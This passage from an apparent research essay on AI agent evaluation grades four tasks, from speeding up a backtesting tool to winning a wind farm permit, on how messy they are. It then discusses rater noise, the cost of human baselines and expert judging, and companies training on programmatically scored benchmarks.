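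| 1 | Some standards are unwritten, but a newcomer could guess or find them | The agent can check parts of the work | Changes are rare or predictable | Someone judges or helps, and has no reason to want the work to fail |
| 2 | Only the person who made the request can supply something essential | Results take days or could have several causes | Unexpected changes force new plans from time to time | Success depends on people whose interests partly conflict with the agent's |
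| 3 | Nobody can say in advance what will be good enough | A single verdict comes months later with few clues to its cause | The rules or goals may change during the work | Opponents respond to what the agent does |

The coding task is METR's eight-hour job of making a backtesting tool 30 times faster. The freelance project is a floor plan from the Remote Labor Index. The shop is a real one, like the one Claudius ran. The permit is for a wind farm that some neighbours oppose.

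| Task | Specification | Feedback | Change | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a backtesting tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw a floor plan for a client | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run a shop for a year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Win a permit for a wind farm | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The floor plan gets a point for specification because the brief is complete but professional standards are mostly unwritten. The shop has a clear goal, to make a profit, and gets new sales figures every day. But a bad week could be due to prices, the weather or a competitor, and customers want lower prices.

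The permit gets the highest grade for specification because an agency that weighs clean electricity against noise for the neighbours can't give the applicant a checklist that guarantees success. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that policy problems have no definitive description, since people disagree about the public good and no objective definition of fairness exists. They called such problems "wicked", in a sense unrelated to Hogarth's. A permit for a garden fence would get much lower grades on every dimension, so "a permit" is too broad a category to grade.

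Turning the grades into horizons requires a penalty for each grade, and we have usable evidence only for specification. Ambiguous instructions in AM-Bench lowered the logit by 1.9 to 2.3. If those instructions are two grades vaguer than the full ones, and slowed people down as much as the vaguer file search did in METR's paper, the penalty is 0.6 to 0.8 per grade. The table uses 0.6 for specification and shows results for three invented values for the other dimensions.

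| Task | Horizon shorter by, if other grades cost 0 | If they cost 0.2 each | If they cost 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Shop | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Wind farm permit | 8 times | 40 times | 200 times |

These aren't estimates of what agents can do. The shop's horizon could be 2 or 32 times shorter than the horizon on tidy tasks, depending entirely on effects that nobody has measured. Slow feedback, change and other people are therefore the most useful things to test next, followed by specification.

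### Raters, judges and month-long work

Raters will disagree about the grades. One might give the wind farm 1 for specification instead of 3, because the outcome is clear: the agency either grants the permit or refuses it. With a penalty of 0.6 per grade, this disagreement changes the horizon by a factor of four.

Disagreement between raters also makes the performance losses look too small. If only 60% of the variation in a grade reflects real differences between tasks and the rest is raters' noise, a regression on that grade alone finds about 60% of the true loss. Averaging the grades of three independent raters would raise this to about 82%. The bias is smaller in experiments that deliberately change one condition of a task, because the researchers know which version is messier. Written examples for each grade would also help, as would measurements such as the number of hours before the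 agent sees a result.

Most month-long tasks have no human baseline. METR counts a month as 167 working hours. With six attempts per task, as in the estimate for week-long tasks, timing 50 month-long tasks would take 25 years of work, and timing 11 versions of each would take 275 years. Estimating an effect from paired versions avoids much of this work because it needs only the ratio of the two human times, and a smaller sample of tasks might be enough to estimate that ratio.

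Past records, such as the hours consultants billed for permit applications, are another source. But applicants who gave up or lost may never have finished their accounts, so the records would over-represent easier cases. The same kind of missing data misleads the manager who sees only the people she hired.

Predicting human times from AI results would take even less work, but it is circular when the aim is to grade messiness. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a method that estimates a task's difficulty from how models perform on it and converts the difficulty to human time. Suppose a strict judge lowers the logit of agents' success rate by 1.04 without affecting how long people take. The method would then give a one-hour task a human time of about 3.3 hours, and the judge's effect on agents would be hidden in that estimate.

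Expert judges are expensive even when the task is short. If three experts each spent half an hour judging a run at $150 an hour, that run would cost $225 to judge. Judging the thousand or so runs that METR makes for each new model would cost about $225,000. The experts could instead judge a random sample of 100 runs for $22,500, and METR could use their scores to correct a program that scores the rest. Each new model needs a new sample, because a program that agreed with human judges on older models may score newer ones far too highly, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index did.

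### Tasks that companies can train on

Building messy tasks that a program can score, for instance with simulated customers and a hidden list of requirements, would save money. But AI companies can train on any task that a program can score. Kwa argues in his January note that to avoid overestimating how models do in the real world, benchmark makers essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies can, which is hard.

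If researchers build simulated agencies that reward well-argued permit applications, and AI companies then train on something similar, slow feedback and opponents might soon hardly reduce AI agents' measured performance on the simulated cases. Real agencies could still be as hard for AI agents as before, if the simulated officials have habits that real ones lack. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent this, because companies can train on tasks of the same kind without seeing the originals.

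Designers can also make messiness seem to hurt AI performance less than it does, even without any involvement from AI companies. Kwa says that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. If designers drop the messy versions that seem hopeless and keep those that seem achievable, the measured effect of messiness will be too small.

A small set of tasks with expert judges could reveal both problems. If agents improve equally on the automatically scored messy tasks and the expert-judged ones, training on simulated messiness carries over to real work. If they improve only on the automatically scored tasks, the fitted penalties for messiness are too low, and the gap between the two sets shows by how much. The judged set has to stay out of training, so its owners can't let companies use the verdicts as rewards, even though expert verdicts are what companies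 would most need to improve their models at such work.
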